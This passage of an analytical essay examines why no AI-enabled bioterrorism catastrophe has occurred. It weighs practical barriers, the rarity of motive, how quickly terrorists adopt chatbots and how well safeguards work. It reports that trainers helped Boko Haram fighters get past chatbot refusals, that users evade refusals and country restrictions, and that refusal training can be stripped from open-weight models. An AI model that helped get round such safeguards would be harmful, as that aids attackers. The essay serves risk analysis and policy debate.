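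Mauroni is more scathing in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. He uses five requirements that the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg published in 2005: an attacker must obtain the right strain, handle it safely, grow it properly, store it and scale up production, and disperse it. Mauroni grants that an unrestricted AI model could help with the three middle steps. He thinks that obtaining and dispersing the strain remain big obstacles, and that the warnings always leave them out.

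The practical barriers that AI doesn't remove limit how likely an attack can become, but AI can still make an attack much more likely than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is one in 100,000. If AI raises the chance at each of the three middle steps to 50% and leaves the first and last unchanged, the total rises to one in 800, which is 125 times as high. Even perfect help with the middle steps could not raise it above one in 100.

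Mauroni and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also disagree about which steps are difficult. He thinks AI can help with the middle steps, where she thinks tacit knowledge matters most. If he is right, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than she believes, but if she is right, AI may add little at any of the five steps. Readers therefore can't combine the two arguments to conclude that all five steps remain difficult.

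### Whether the barriers will last

Past failures show that the barriers were real at the time, but not that they are permanent, and some were weakening before chatbots appeared. Suppliers sell kits for laboratory tasks that scientists once had to work out for themselves. Cloud laboratories, automated facilities that run experiments for remote customers, reduce the need for hands-on skill. Hiebert quotes Roger Brent and two colleagues from RAND, including its president, Jason Matheny, who argue that the barriers that still hold back some groups are "falling apart".

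Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new tools create problems of their own. Scientists who use kits constantly ask each other why a kit has failed, and a fix that works in one laboratory often doesn't work in another. A novice may not be able to tell whether the kit or their own mistake caused the failure. Cloud laboratories have limits too. Transformer reports that bioengineering tasks such as making proteins are still too complex to automate fully.

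Her reply is convincing about kits on their own, but it implies that troubleshooting is the scarce skill, and troubleshooting is where AI has improved most. After o3 did well on the virology troubleshooting test, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which had built the test, began to doubt the concept of tacit knowledge. He told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to hold so many scattered pieces of information in mind, while a model can do so without that experience. This would explain some apparent manual skill, but not the sapphire measurements, where the crucial piece of information had never reached Western scientists in any form. The Active Site trial, in which models gave novices no significant advantage, suggests that a high score on a written test doesn't settle whether tacit knowledge is a barrier.

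Aum's mistake in Tokyo was partly poor planning. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where or how to release the sarin. Advice might have helped with that, and Götting notes that researchers understand the operational side of such attacks less well than the laboratory side. Mauroni may therefore be wrong that AI can help little with dispersal.

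Better advice on dispersal would not have helped the biological programme, because the liquid was harmless however the cult spread it. But some of the biological errors were also elementary. Aum sprayed tons of the liquid despite test results suggesting that its toxin didn't work. A competent adviser would have told its leaders that they had failed. It is doubtful that they would have listened, since CNAS reports that senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara.

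Nobody can tell from history how much of the barrier was knowledge and how much was skill. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks "throughout all of history", too few to show whether a lack of knowledge held people back. None of the groups that failed before chatbots had an expert adviser on call at every step, which also limits what we can conclude from their failures.

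## The view that few people want to cause mass death

Some people already have the skills that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, and almost none of them has attacked anyone, so practical difficulty can't be the whole explanation. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, according to Transformer. Steph Batalis told the publication that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". On this view, a catastrophe requires someone with both the ability and the wish to kill on a large scale, and such people are so rare that decades can pass between serious attempts.

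The doctorate figure overstates the number of capable people, because many biologists never handle a virus. Righetti counts about 2,600 new US doctorates a year in the relevant kinds of laboratory biology, and thinks that about a fifth of those who hold one could make a virus from scratch. That still leaves about 33,000 people worldwide who have both the skill and the money for equipment.

### The record of biological attacks

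The largest bioterrorist attack in US history took place in Oregon in 1984. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. They made 751 people ill, 45 of whom went to hospital. The group had a medical laboratory and a trained nurse but little other expertise, which shows that people with modest skills can carry out some biological attacks. Nobody died, largely because the attackers only needed to make voters ill.

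The deadliest attack came in 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US senators and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others were infected, and investigators concluded that the sender had sophisticated equipment and specialist knowledge, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory. He died before any trial, and some people still dispute his guilt. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the few people who needed no help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats such insiders as a separate danger because they can get around checks and monitoring, which makes AI models' safeguards less effective against them.

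Scientists tend to find the record reassuring. Most of the Swiss life scientists consulted for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. They pointed out that the tools had been available for years and that the anthrax letters were the only large-scale misuse of research. Only one had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. Scientists have an interest in light regulation, but their account fits the public record.

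The number of past attacks depends on what counts as one. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen in history, but a database that Righetti uses lists 130 attempts by terrorists to obtain biological agents, of which 26 succeeded. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes about one biological attack a year, and cites research on chemical and biological terrorism in which each tenfold increase in casualties made an attack roughly three times rarer. Together, these figures imply an attack with more than 1,000 casualties about once every 32 years. This pattern is consistent with the lack of catastrophes so far, but it can't separate motive from ability, because an attacker who wants few deaths and one who tries and fails to kill many both add a low casualty count to the data.

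### Why most violent groups choose other weapons

David Manheim told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Those who do usually want publicity for a cause or revenge on a particular enemy, and a bomb or an assassination serves those aims more reliably than a disease. A contagious disease could also kill the group's own supporters. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. Al-Qaeda's leaders even hesitated over the plan for 9/11 because of its "scale and complexity". The Covid-19 pandemic showed how much harm a virus could do, yet it does not seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons.

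Someone who wants to cause an epidemic must also persist. Righetti used past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters to estimate how long people would keep trying. Of those willing to spend a month on making a weapon capable of causing one, he thinks about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. Most would give up or turn to something easier. If AI shortened a year's work to three months, it could therefore increase the number of successful attacks without changing anyone's aims.

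Some people have fewer reasons to hold back. Apocalyptic cults such as Aum may want mass death for its own sake. A few violent environmentalists see humanity as the problem, and a few extreme anti-natalists, who think it wrong to bring people into existence, might also try to end existing lives. Lone attackers have no organisation to protect and fewer allies to lose. Righetti cites research that found online communities discussing pathogens and accepting that bystanders would die. Some chatbot users have asked about poisons and weapons, and some members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram are open to mass-casualty weapons.

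Focusing on loners may be a mistake. Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who complain that AI companies and their advisers concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups. A state may already have the skilled people that a loner lacks. If its leaders decided to use a biological weapon, it would not help that few individuals want to cause mass death.

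### How numbers and skill combine

Nelson had examined the same question earlier with Anders Sandberg. Their paper, *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), treats the attack chain as *N* independent steps. Attackers differ in "power", which covers resources as well as skill. Power follows a power law, so there are a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. The chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from nearly zero for the weakest actors to nearly one for the strongest. The expected number of successes at a given level of power is therefore:

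*successes = number of actors at that level × (chance of completing one step)ᴺ*

A simplified version with two groups and invented numbers shows what happens as the chain gets shorter.

| Steps in the chain | Successes among 10,000 weak actors (10% chance per step) | Successes among 10 strong actors (90% chance per step) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.001 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

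With seven steps, almost every success comes from the ten strong actors, but with three, more come from the weak ones. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when many steps are needed, the culprit is likely to be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous, and that this can reverse quickly as steps disappear. Making several steps easier has much the same effect as removing some of them, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which applies the model to an AI system for designing proteins.

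This helps explain why the rarity of the motive could have been enough protection in the past. When the chain was long, only a few powerful actors could cause mass death, so only their intentions mattered. A shorter chain gives far more people that ability, and a wish shared by one person in several million then becomes dangerous.

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out whether a newly designed organism would spread in the outside world is enormously harder than the other steps. Spread depends mostly on the hosts and their surroundings, so he thinks nobody can calculate it from the design, and that even a superintelligent AI would lack the necessary data. If he is right, only well-resourced programmes can produce such an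 agent, and the number of unskilled people who want one has little effect on the risk.

Righetti's argument concerns new agents that could cause a global catastrophe. It applies much less to a known disease or an attack that kills a few thousand people. He also accepts that an attacker might take a chance on an untested agent, and estimates that a successful release would have about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

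### What the number of attempts does to the estimate

Righetti's model for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, covers attacks by individuals and groups of up to five people. For each level of education, he estimated how many people could make a virus and overcome the other obstacles to an attack, and how many per million would try in a given year, where trying means spending at least a month on it. The last column is the product of his central figures.

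| Group | People capable of an attack | Attempts per million people per year | Expected attacks per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.0066 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.0030 |
| Others | 49,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 171,000 | | 0.0101 |

The total is about one attack a century. If each attack has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.2%. His published estimate of 0.15% comes from simulations that allow for the uncertainty in every figure. Biologists with doctorates make up 13% of the people capable of an attack but account for 65% of the expected attacks, because he assumes they are the most likely to try.

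The attempt rates are very uncertain. For the biologists, his central figure is 0.3 per million, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 3. If people's skill and AI's capabilities stay the same, multiplying all three rates by ten raises the risk of an epidemic to 2% a year, and dividing them by ten lowers it to 0.02%.

Righetti had little direct evidence for these rates, so he relied on analogies. One database of past plots contained about two science graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. He also judged epidemic terrorism to be more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, serial killings, suicides by pilots or plots to assassinate US presidents, but he worried that the records missed many attempts. In the end he assumed it was about as common as the publicly listed presidential plots, of which there have been about 32 in 400 million person-years,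 or 0.08 per million people a year.

These guesses are sensible, but they are based partly on how rare past attempts are, so the model's low result is not independent evidence that few people are willing.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei accepts that skill and murderous intent rarely go together, but he fears that AI will supply the skill to people who already have the intent. As Transformer quotes him, "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". *Dark Speculation* (2025) credits a similar idea to the AI risk analyst Holden Karnofsky. The good behaviour of biologists shows that skilled people seldom want to attack, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry about people who lack the skill.

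In Righetti's rates, biologists with doctorates are 30 times as likely to make an attempt as people without a science degree. This can be reconciled with Amodei's view if unskilled people are more willing than biologists but try less often because they have less hope of success. Righetti points out that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. If lack of ability has put unskilled people off, the number of past attempts understates the number of willing people, and better AI would lead to more attempts as well as more successes.

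The effect could be large. If everyone capable of an attack today became as likely to try as the biologists, the risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.2% to about 1% a year, even without AI making anyone more capable. In Righetti's scenario where AI teaches laboratory skills and helps with planning, the number of capable people rises to 981,000. If they all tried at the biologists' rate, the risk would be about 6% a year. Righetti's own estimate for the scenario is 1.0%, because he only doubles the attempt rates of the two groups without doctorates. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from a guess about how people would behave if they thought they could succeed.

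Other writers are divided on that guess. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that as AI capabilities spread to more actors, successful attacks are highly likely to increase but attempts are unlikely to. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, and expects many people and groups to be motivated to attack once the technology is widely available. It gives no estimate of how many, and its author admits to relying on "vibes and heuristics".

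Righetti's figures partly support Amodei, even if willing people are as rare as Righetti thinks. He puts about 220 million people in his three groups, most of whom could not make a virus. If his attempt rates apply to all of them, two or three people a year already spend at least a month trying, and about one attempt in 260 leads to an attack. On those numbers, the rarity of the motive can't by itself explain the absence of catastrophes. Lack of ability must also be part of the explanation, and AI might change that. Amodei still has to show that AI can supply enough of the missing ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while their limited expertise and the physical work still hold them back.

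### Why surveys and convictions cannot settle it

Surveys are poor at finding people this rare. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder, a survey of 10,000 people would almost certainly miss them all. If one respondent in a thousand said yes as a joke or by mistake, false answers would outnumber true ones by a thousand to one. Asking about extreme beliefs doesn't help much, because hardly anyone acts on them. Righetti multiplied the number of believers by the share who turn violent and got estimates from 0.00002 to 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Specialists' estimates also vary widely. In the survey he used, their estimates for science graduates ran from 0.01 to 100 per million, though he suspects that some respondents misread the question.

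Convictions cover only people who tried and got caught, and the public record misses many plots that the police stopped. State and local authorities in the US have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they prevent. Righetti found about eight publicly known incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a plant poison, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it.

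Court records also lag behind events. In one study that Righetti cites, the average lone attacker went 1,900 days, or more than five years, between the first preparatory act and arrest. At that pace, someone who began planning with a chatbot in 2023 would not be arrested until 2028. Past rates may also be a bad guide to future ones, because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

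Righetti thinks governments with secret information could reduce the uncertainty. Their files might contain evidence of foiled plots and abandoned attempts, but not of the people who would have tried if they had thought they could succeed.

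## The view that criminals and terrorists adopt new technology slowly

Violent groups often keep to the methods they know, so people who want to cause mass death may still not use AI to do it. Adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and a given group using it effectively. A long lag could explain the lack of catastrophes since 2023, but some groups started using chatbots within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their documented uses involved guns, bombs and raids, not weapons of mass destruction.

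### Why adoption might be slow

Terrorists can usually get what they want with familiar weapons. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007), by the terrorism scholar Adam Dolnik, compared several groups, including Aum Shinrikyo and the Greek group 17 November, and found that most terrorists change their methods rarely and in small steps. 17 November killed people with the same .45 pistols for years, while Aum was unusual in favoring exotic weapons.

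Andrew Glazzard and two colleagues at Coventry University apply this view to AI in CTC Sentinel (2026). They argue that terrorists mostly innovate by finding new uses for ordinary things. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA built bombs with a cheap Swiss timer designed to remind drivers when their parking ran out. More recently, terrorists turned to knives and vehicles while political leaders warned of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

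Experiments are also more dangerous for a terrorist than for a company, which loses money if a product fails. A failed bomb can kill its maker, and a failed plot can lead the police to everyone involved.

Secrecy makes training harder. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* cites the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, who argues that staying hidden takes time away from planning attacks. Members have to communicate to plan well, but the more they communicate, the more the security services can intercept. Asking a chatbot instead of a colleague is also risky, because the company that runs it may keep a record of the conversation.

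Practical skills tend to pass from person to person, and a group can lose them. In the mid-2010s, Islamic State's engineers in Iraq and Syria made their vehicle bombs deadlier through trial and error. Broekaert and Clarke report that the bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of those engineers had died.

In *Power to the People* (2020), Audrey Kurth Cronin concludes that violent groups favour technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, effective, useful for several purposes, mature, on general sale and easy to adapt. Nobody has tested this list against data, as CTC Sentinel points out. A chatbot has most of these qualities, whereas a biological weapon is not simple, mature or on sale, so on Cronin's account the same group could adopt chatbots quickly and biological weapons slowly or never.

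### How long earlier lags lasted

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. Twelve years later, the Russian revolutionary group People's Will began using it in attempts to kill Tsar Alexander II.

Terrorists adopted small drones faster. Ready-to-fly camera drones became widely available around 2013, when the Chinese company DJI launched its Phantom. Islamic State at first used drones to film propaganda. In October 2016, nearly four years after the Phantom's launch, it killed two Kurdish fighters with explosives hidden in a small drone.

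Islamic State began using drones in attacks well before most other groups. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that recorded drone strikes rose 115-fold between 2018 and 2025, and that 565 armed groups, including regular militaries, had carried out at least one by then. The date of the first attack shows how fast the most capable group moved, and a typical group may take years longer.

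Terrorists have been much quicker to adopt communication technology. Glazzard and his colleagues describe them as early adopters of newspapers, television and social media, because terrorism is a form of communication. Chatbots can write propaganda and give technical advice, so history supports a short lag for propaganda and a longer one for technical advice.

In 2009 President Obama warned that al-Qaeda and other groups wanted to launch cyberattacks on the United States. CTC Sentinel reports that, 17 years later, nobody can confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. A delay that long is hard to distinguish from a lack of interest. Calling it a lag assumes that the groups will eventually adopt the technology, and the lag explanation for biological weapons rests on the same assumption.

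### What cybercriminals thought of chatbots

Cybercriminals were unenthusiastic about AI at first, although they might be expected to adopt it fastest because they already work with computers and can make money from small improvements. In November 2023 the security company Sophos published *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a study of discussions on four criminal forums. Many members doubted that chatbots were much use to them, and some suspected that sellers of criminal chatbots were cheating their customers. Most attempts to write malware with AI were rudimentary. When Sophos looked again in January 2025, it still found considerable scepticism, although some criminals had begun to use AI for routine work such as spam.

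Criminals built and sold their own AI tools during this period. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) mentions WormGPT and FraudGPT, which were aimed at hackers and fraudsters. But the sale of these tools does not show that they worked or that many people used them. In May 2026, CTC Sentinel reported that AI had not yet significantly disrupted the business of cybercrime.

Forum posts are also an imperfect guide to what the most skilled criminals do, because someone who has found a profitable use for a new tool has little reason to tell competitors about it. The Sophos studies also predate the AI-assisted hacking campaigns that Anthropic has reported. The forums are therefore good evidence that criminals hesitated in 2023 and 2024, but not that they still lag today.

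### Islamic State's supporters

Islamic State's online supporters took up generative AI quickly. Broekaert and Clarke first saw them using it to make propaganda images in about 2023. In August of that year, nine months after ChatGPT's release, an unofficial media outlet that supports the group published advice on using the chatbot safely.

Some Islamic State supporters had religious doubts about using AI. In March 2024, after the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall, one supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter, and others argued about whether they could use a technology trained on the data of unbelievers. They compromised by blurring the presenter's face in later videos. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch called using AI a religious duty for every Muslim, but it soon withdrew that ruling.

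The magazine's practical advice was shallow; one suggestion was to ask a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business. Judged by its publications, the movement would have seemed years away from using AI in combat.

### The Boko Haram study

The most important evidence against a long lag is a July 2026 study of Boko Haram in Nigeria by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said that both of the group's rival factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State, used mainstream chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

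Former members of the Islamic State faction said that foreign jihadists held repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and helped when the chatbots refused to answer. Members of the other faction said they had received training through different contacts.

Both factions then set up AI units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts their size at five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots, so they passed questions up to a commander or the unit and got the answers back the same way. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the factions staffed the units with trusted bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers.

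This arrangement avoided several usual causes of delay. Only a few people had to learn the new skill, and leaders could limit who had access to it. Poor internet access also mattered less. Glazzard and his colleagues had cited Chad, where only 13% of people were online in 2025, as an example of how unevenly digital technology has spread. Boko Haram operates across the Chadian border, but a unit of 20 needs only a few connected laptops. Skills still passed through personal networks, as the theory of slow adoption predicts, but they spread quickly.

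The units asked AI for help with ordinary military problems, such as identifying captured weapons, fixing faulty ones, making explosives more powerful, planning raids and reviewing what had gone wrong. One former fighter recalled that the group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

AI advice did not remove the need for practice. When army trenches blocked their attacks, fighters asked AI how to jump the trenches on motorcycles, as they had seen people do in a film. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 men died in training and eight made the jump. Another former fighter had told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gave accuracy, but learning the jump still took trial and error.

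### How far to trust the study

The study depends on what former armed-group members remember, and they may have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own part. According to AFP's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, the accounts cover 2023 and 2024, and only one person could speak about 2025. They therefore provide little evidence of how newer models or their safeguards would have performed.

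Juelich did not measure uplift, and HSToday notes that she doesn't claim AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Members said AI helped them build stronger bombs, but the foreign jihadists who taught them to use AI may also have brought other expertise. The interviews don't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbots, the trainers or practice.

The number of attacks doesn't settle this either. According to Vision of Humanity, the Islamic State faction carried out 20 attacks in 2024 and 92 in 2025, when it killed 384 people. AI may not explain the increase, because the faction already had AI training in 2024, when attacks were few, and many other things affect the course of a war.

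Boko Haram may also be unusual. ASIS International describes it as one of the most adaptable violent groups in the world, and it had help from Islamic State's international network. Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates. That is plausible, but it is an inference.

The study provides much better evidence about whether the group adopted AI than about how much AI helped. A former commander can remember a training session or a new unit more reliably than he can judge what made a bomb more powerful, and members of two rival factions gave similar accounts. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the interviews supported his own early findings, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. Even if the members' dates are off by a year, the lag was shorter than for drones.

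### Plots in Europe and North America

A lone attacker can use a chatbot without a training programme or a leader's permission. The ICCT analysis published in October 2026 examines twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which people got help from chatbots. It covers only the use of AI to prepare violence and leaves out propaganda, which is far more common.

Some plotters in Broekaert and Webber's database of 2025 cases used AI to learn about explosives or how to avoid detection (*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, 2025). Others used it to make images of the attack they were planning, or to refine their tactics in conversation. An internet search could have provided much of this information, but a chatbot can adapt its answers to the person asking and respond to follow-up questions.

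The attacks were mostly small. In January 2025 a man who had consulted ChatGPT about explosives blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. That May another man who had used a chatbot bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Each attack injured several people, but only the attacker died. ASIS International reports that a 16-year-old in Finland spent months preparing with a chatbot before he stabbed three girls at his school, all of whom survived. Allen's list of cases from 2025 also includes a foiled plot in Singapore and an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers.

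Some cases were barely plots. In April 2025, Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser who had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found violent fantasies in his chat logs but no imminent attack.

The deadliest known example is an explosion near Delhi's Red Fort that killed at least a dozen people in November 2025, outside the area that ICCT studied. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that, according to the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, the al-Qaeda-aligned cell behind the explosion had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. This does not show that the cell needed AI to build the bomb.

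Only a small share of known terrorism still involves AI. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that EU countries recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, about half of which failed or were stopped, and that police arrested 486 suspects. ICCT's count of eleven AI-related plots covers a longer period and also includes North America, so the comparison is rough. The true share could be much higher, since police don't always search suspects' chat histories or publish what they find.

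European security services had not seen a major change in the threat either. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries, most published in 2025, and found the overall threat persistent but broadly stable. Terrorists can evidently adopt a technology quickly without becoming much more dangerous.

### Researchers lagged too

Terrorists appeared to adopt AI slowly partly because observers were slow to find out what they were doing. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated. It reported that Boko Haram's Islamic State faction used AI to edit videos and written messages. But former members say the faction had been training commanders to use AI since 2023.

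Even in 2026, the jihadism scholar Thomas Hegghammer wrote in a working paper cited by CTC Sentinel that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, and suggested they had no operational need for it. Researchers had mostly studied what groups put online, so they were bound to find propaganda, which groups want people to see, and miss planning, which groups hide.

The public learned about Boko Haram's AI training three years after it began. If another group had started using AI for a biological weapon in 2025, a similar delay would mean the public would not learn of it until 2028, unless the group attacked or police announced arrests first. The lack of public evidence for such a project is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

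### What remains of the lag explanation

The known dates show how much faster some groups took up chatbots than earlier technologies.

| Technology and use | Became available | Early use | Approximate lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamite, for assassination | 1867 | People's Will, 1879 | 12 years |
| Small drones, for bombing | 2013 | Islamic State, October 2016 | Nearly 4 years |
| Chatbots, with advice on safe use | November 2022 | Islamic State supporters, August 2023 | 9 months |
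| Chatbots, for military operations | November 2022 | Boko Haram, training from 2023 | About a year or less |
| Chatbots, for a lone attacker's bomb | November 2022 | Las Vegas, January 2025 | 2 years |

The comparison with dynamite and drones is loose, because those are weapons or can carry them, while a chatbot only gives advice. It is still enough to reject the idea that terrorists in general haven't discovered chatbots yet.

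No public evidence shows a terrorist group using AI to make a weapon capable of mass death. Some of Juelich's interviewees said that Boko Haram had considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI remained conventional. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which considers biological, chemical and cyber attacks, treats the first major AI-enabled attack as still to come.

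These facts fit a narrower version of the lag explanation, in which groups quickly use AI to improve what they already do but take much longer to move to an unfamiliar kind of weapon. A bomb-maker in one of Boko Haram's AI units could check a chatbot's advice against years of experience. He would have far more trouble spotting a mistake in advice about growing a virus, and would also need a laboratory and probably new colleagues.

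This version overlaps a good deal with the other explanations. Groups that hold back because biological weapons are hard to make face a practical barrier, while those that hold back because bombs serve their aims better lack a motive and may never change their minds. Slow adoption is a separate explanation only for groups that want such a weapon, could make one with AI's help and have not got round to trying.

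For those groups, the lag should be measured from the date when AI became useful for the task, not from ChatGPT's release. If that date was April 2025, when o3 passed the virology test, a lag as long as the one for drones would last until early 2029, and one as long as dynamite's would last until 2037. A one-year lag, like Boko Haram's with chatbots, would have ended in April 2026, but a group would still have needed months to make the weapon. All three lags are compatible with no catastrophe having occurred by December 2026.

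The shortest of these lags has become more plausible since Boko Haram set up its units. A group that already has accounts, laptops and trained staff can question each new model as soon as it comes out, with almost no extra training, whereas people who wanted to use dynamite or drones had to learn to handle a new device. If safeguards don't stop the group from getting useful answers, most of the remaining delay will come from laboratory work.

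## The view that safeguards worked

Perhaps some people wanted to use AI for mass killing, and companies or governments stopped them. This explanation combines three claims: that safeguards block harmful requests, that they deter or delay people who want to do harm, and that they prevented a catastrophe. There is good evidence that safeguards block harmful requests. The evidence on deterrence and delay is patchy, and no public case shows safeguards preventing a catastrophe.

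### Safeguards inside AI companies

Refusal training works best on people who are open about wanting to do harm. In one hacking case from its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the purpose was less obvious. Users can also learn to get past refusals, as Boko Haram's fighters did with help from their trainers. Anyone with an open-weight model can remove the refusal training altogether.

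Someone whose wording gets the model to answer still has to get past the classifier, which can block a whole dangerous subject, however innocent the request sounds. But the classifier can't reliably detect why someone is asking. A vaccine researcher and a weapons scientist may need the same information about a virus, so a classifier strict enough to stop the weapons scientist will also obstruct the vaccine researcher.

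Account monitoring can reveal patterns that a single request doesn't, because investigators look at all of a user's activity. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. The company can ban users it considers dangerous, but by then they may already have the answers they wanted, and they may return under another name.

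Companies also restrict who can use their models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, and it can enforce that rule without judging anyone's science. In two of its five biological cases, it banned the accounts for breaking this rule. The users had already got around the restrictions before Anthropic caught them, so the restrictions delayed them at most. A stricter approach is to check who researchers are and give only approved ones the most powerful help with biology. Anthropic now thinks this is the only safe way to offer such help.

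A company can close an account, but it can't search a house or arrest anyone, so stopping a determined attacker may require a report to the authorities. No US federal law requires AI companies to report users who ask about weapons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days.

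For now, AI companies decide for themselves whether to report users to the authorities. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year. Some employees wanted to refer more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. Both sides had a point. Most people who write something alarming to a chatbot will never attack anyone, but if a company only bans the few who might, they can carry on elsewhere.

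### Screening of DNA orders

DNA screening takes place outside AI companies, so it can still work when a chatbot has provided dangerous information. A supplier compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Someone with perfect instructions for building a virus would still need the genetic material. Screening does nothing about weapons that don't require custom DNA, such as the salmonella used in Oregon in 1984 or most poisons.

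In the United States, screening has been mostly voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the government's guidance back to 2010, when screening was only recommended. An executive order later made screening a condition of federal research funding, but another order in mid-2025 reversed this and left the rules uncertain.

The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. The policy will come fully into force in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will then have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged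 orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal funding for up to five years.

The policy also changes who checks that screening works. Under the previous framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will now set standards and test the screening systems, though the policy makes these duties depend on available funding.

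The largest gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It therefore does not cover a lone attacker spending his own money, the kind of person many of the AI warnings are about. Suppliers that also serve federally funded researchers may decide to screen everyone, but they are not required to. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening to the whole US market, but Congress has passed neither.

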